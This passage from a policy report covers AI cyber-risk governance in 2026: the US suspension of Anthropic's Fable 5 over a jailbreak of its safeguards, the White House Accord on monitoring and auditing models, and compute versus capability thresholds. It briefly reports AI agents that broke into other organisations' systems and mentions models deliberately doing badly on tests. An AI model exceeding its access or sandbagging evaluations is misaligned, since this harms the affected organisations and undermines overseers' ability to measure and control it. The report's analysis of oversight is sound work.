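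Anthropic had an interest in making the report look minor, and the government has not published its own evidence. If Anthropic is right about the comparison, blocking Fable 5 only denied attackers help they could already get elsewhere. The government could still have worried that someone would widen a small gap in the safeguards into a large one. Anthropic says that testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a broad range of forbidden help, but it expects someone to find one eventually.

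The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that this followed security commitments from Anthropic, which promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power.

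Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter refuses more harmless programming requests. According to the company, government testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The dispute showed that although AISI and CAISI can estimate how good a model is at hacking, there is no agreed scale for how serious a flaw in its safeguards is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion would have been decisive in June. But the companies writing the scale would have their own models scored on it, so a government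 would need to check the scores itself.

### The White House Accord

By September, the administration was under pressure over a different problem, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

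On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

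The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that the companies had agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

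Mascellino's account mentions no capability level at which a company must do more. The auditors are to judge whether a company's controls work, which governments have measured much less than models' skills. Their findings could fill this gap if the companies or the government publish them.

### Two triggers for rules

Governments that want stricter rules for the most dangerous models have tried to identify them by how much computing went into training them and by what they can do in tests.

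The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety test results to the government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

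A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a model can't lower that total by refusing questions or deliberately doing badly on tests. But computing is only a proxy for risk, and it becomes a worse one as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of skill halves each year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train could be matched three years later with 5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

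A threshold based on training compute also misses improvements made after training, such as those from a larger token budget or a better scaffold. The AI Act partly accounts for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. But the Commission needs evidence of what a model can do to designate it well.

The American order of June 2026 is based on that evidence. It gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified hacking test and to set the threshold for a "covered" model, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. This approach should cover an efficient model that took little computing to train, and leave out a large model with no unusual hacking ability.

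A threshold based on a hacking test has different weaknesses. It can be applied only after the model is built, and testing requires the developer's cooperation unless the weights are public. A poor scaffold or a small token budget could cause a dangerous model to score below the threshold. The test also covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that was exceptionally good at biology but mediocre at hacking.

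Capability scores also don't account for safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so they should score about the same when tested without safeguards, yet Anthropic considered only one of them safe for the public. A threshold based on that score would treat the two alike and could not have settled the June dispute over whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough.

The two triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. Governments can use training compute to choose which models to test before release, then use the results, including those from tests of safeguards, to decide which models need stricter rules. The AI Act already follows part of this sequence by requiring tests above its compute threshold. The sequence would still need a way to catch small models that are unexpectedly capable.

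### Acting early or late

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem behind these choices the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early, weak evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready.

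A government that waits for a clear rise in attacks before acting may have too little time left to respond, partly because AI capabilities are improving so quickly. Progress has been faster than both of AISI's trends. Open-weight models have reached a given level of hacking skill within months of closed ones, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Replacing old computer systems or cryptography can take years. The Five Eyes agencies told leaders that their assumptions about risk could be out of date within months, and AISI wrote in May that the time to invest in basic security was now.

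Critics of early restrictions can point out that the tests leave out much of what determines harm. Nobody has responded to alarms on AISI's test networks, the main laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, and attackers still exploit only a small share of known software flaws. A security researcher raised another concern, telling Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that limiting access to the best American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what attackers will be able to do next.

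The June order is the critics' best example. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. The company still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

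Some critics also suspect that security is not always the real motive. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests, which is a broader aim than fixing a jailbreak. The order's use of nationality is also odd as a safety measure, since a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. The reason may be legal, because export controls only reach foreigners, but outsiders can't tell without the text of the order.

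Much of this disagreement arises because people are considering different kinds of action. A trend is good enough evidence for measures that are inexpensive, reversible or useful anyway, such as patching, building harder tests or giving defenders early access to new models. It is much weaker evidence for withdrawing a particular model from its users, because a government would first need to know what the model adds to tools already available and how well its safeguards work.

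Agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger which response could ease the dilemma that the International AI Safety Report discusses. Governments could then act quickly without inventing a rule for each case. Companies and independent researchers would need to see the triggers, but the threshold for a "covered" model is classified. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework that accompanies the threshold. Anthropic also wants a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases, so that defenders know which models they will be able to use.
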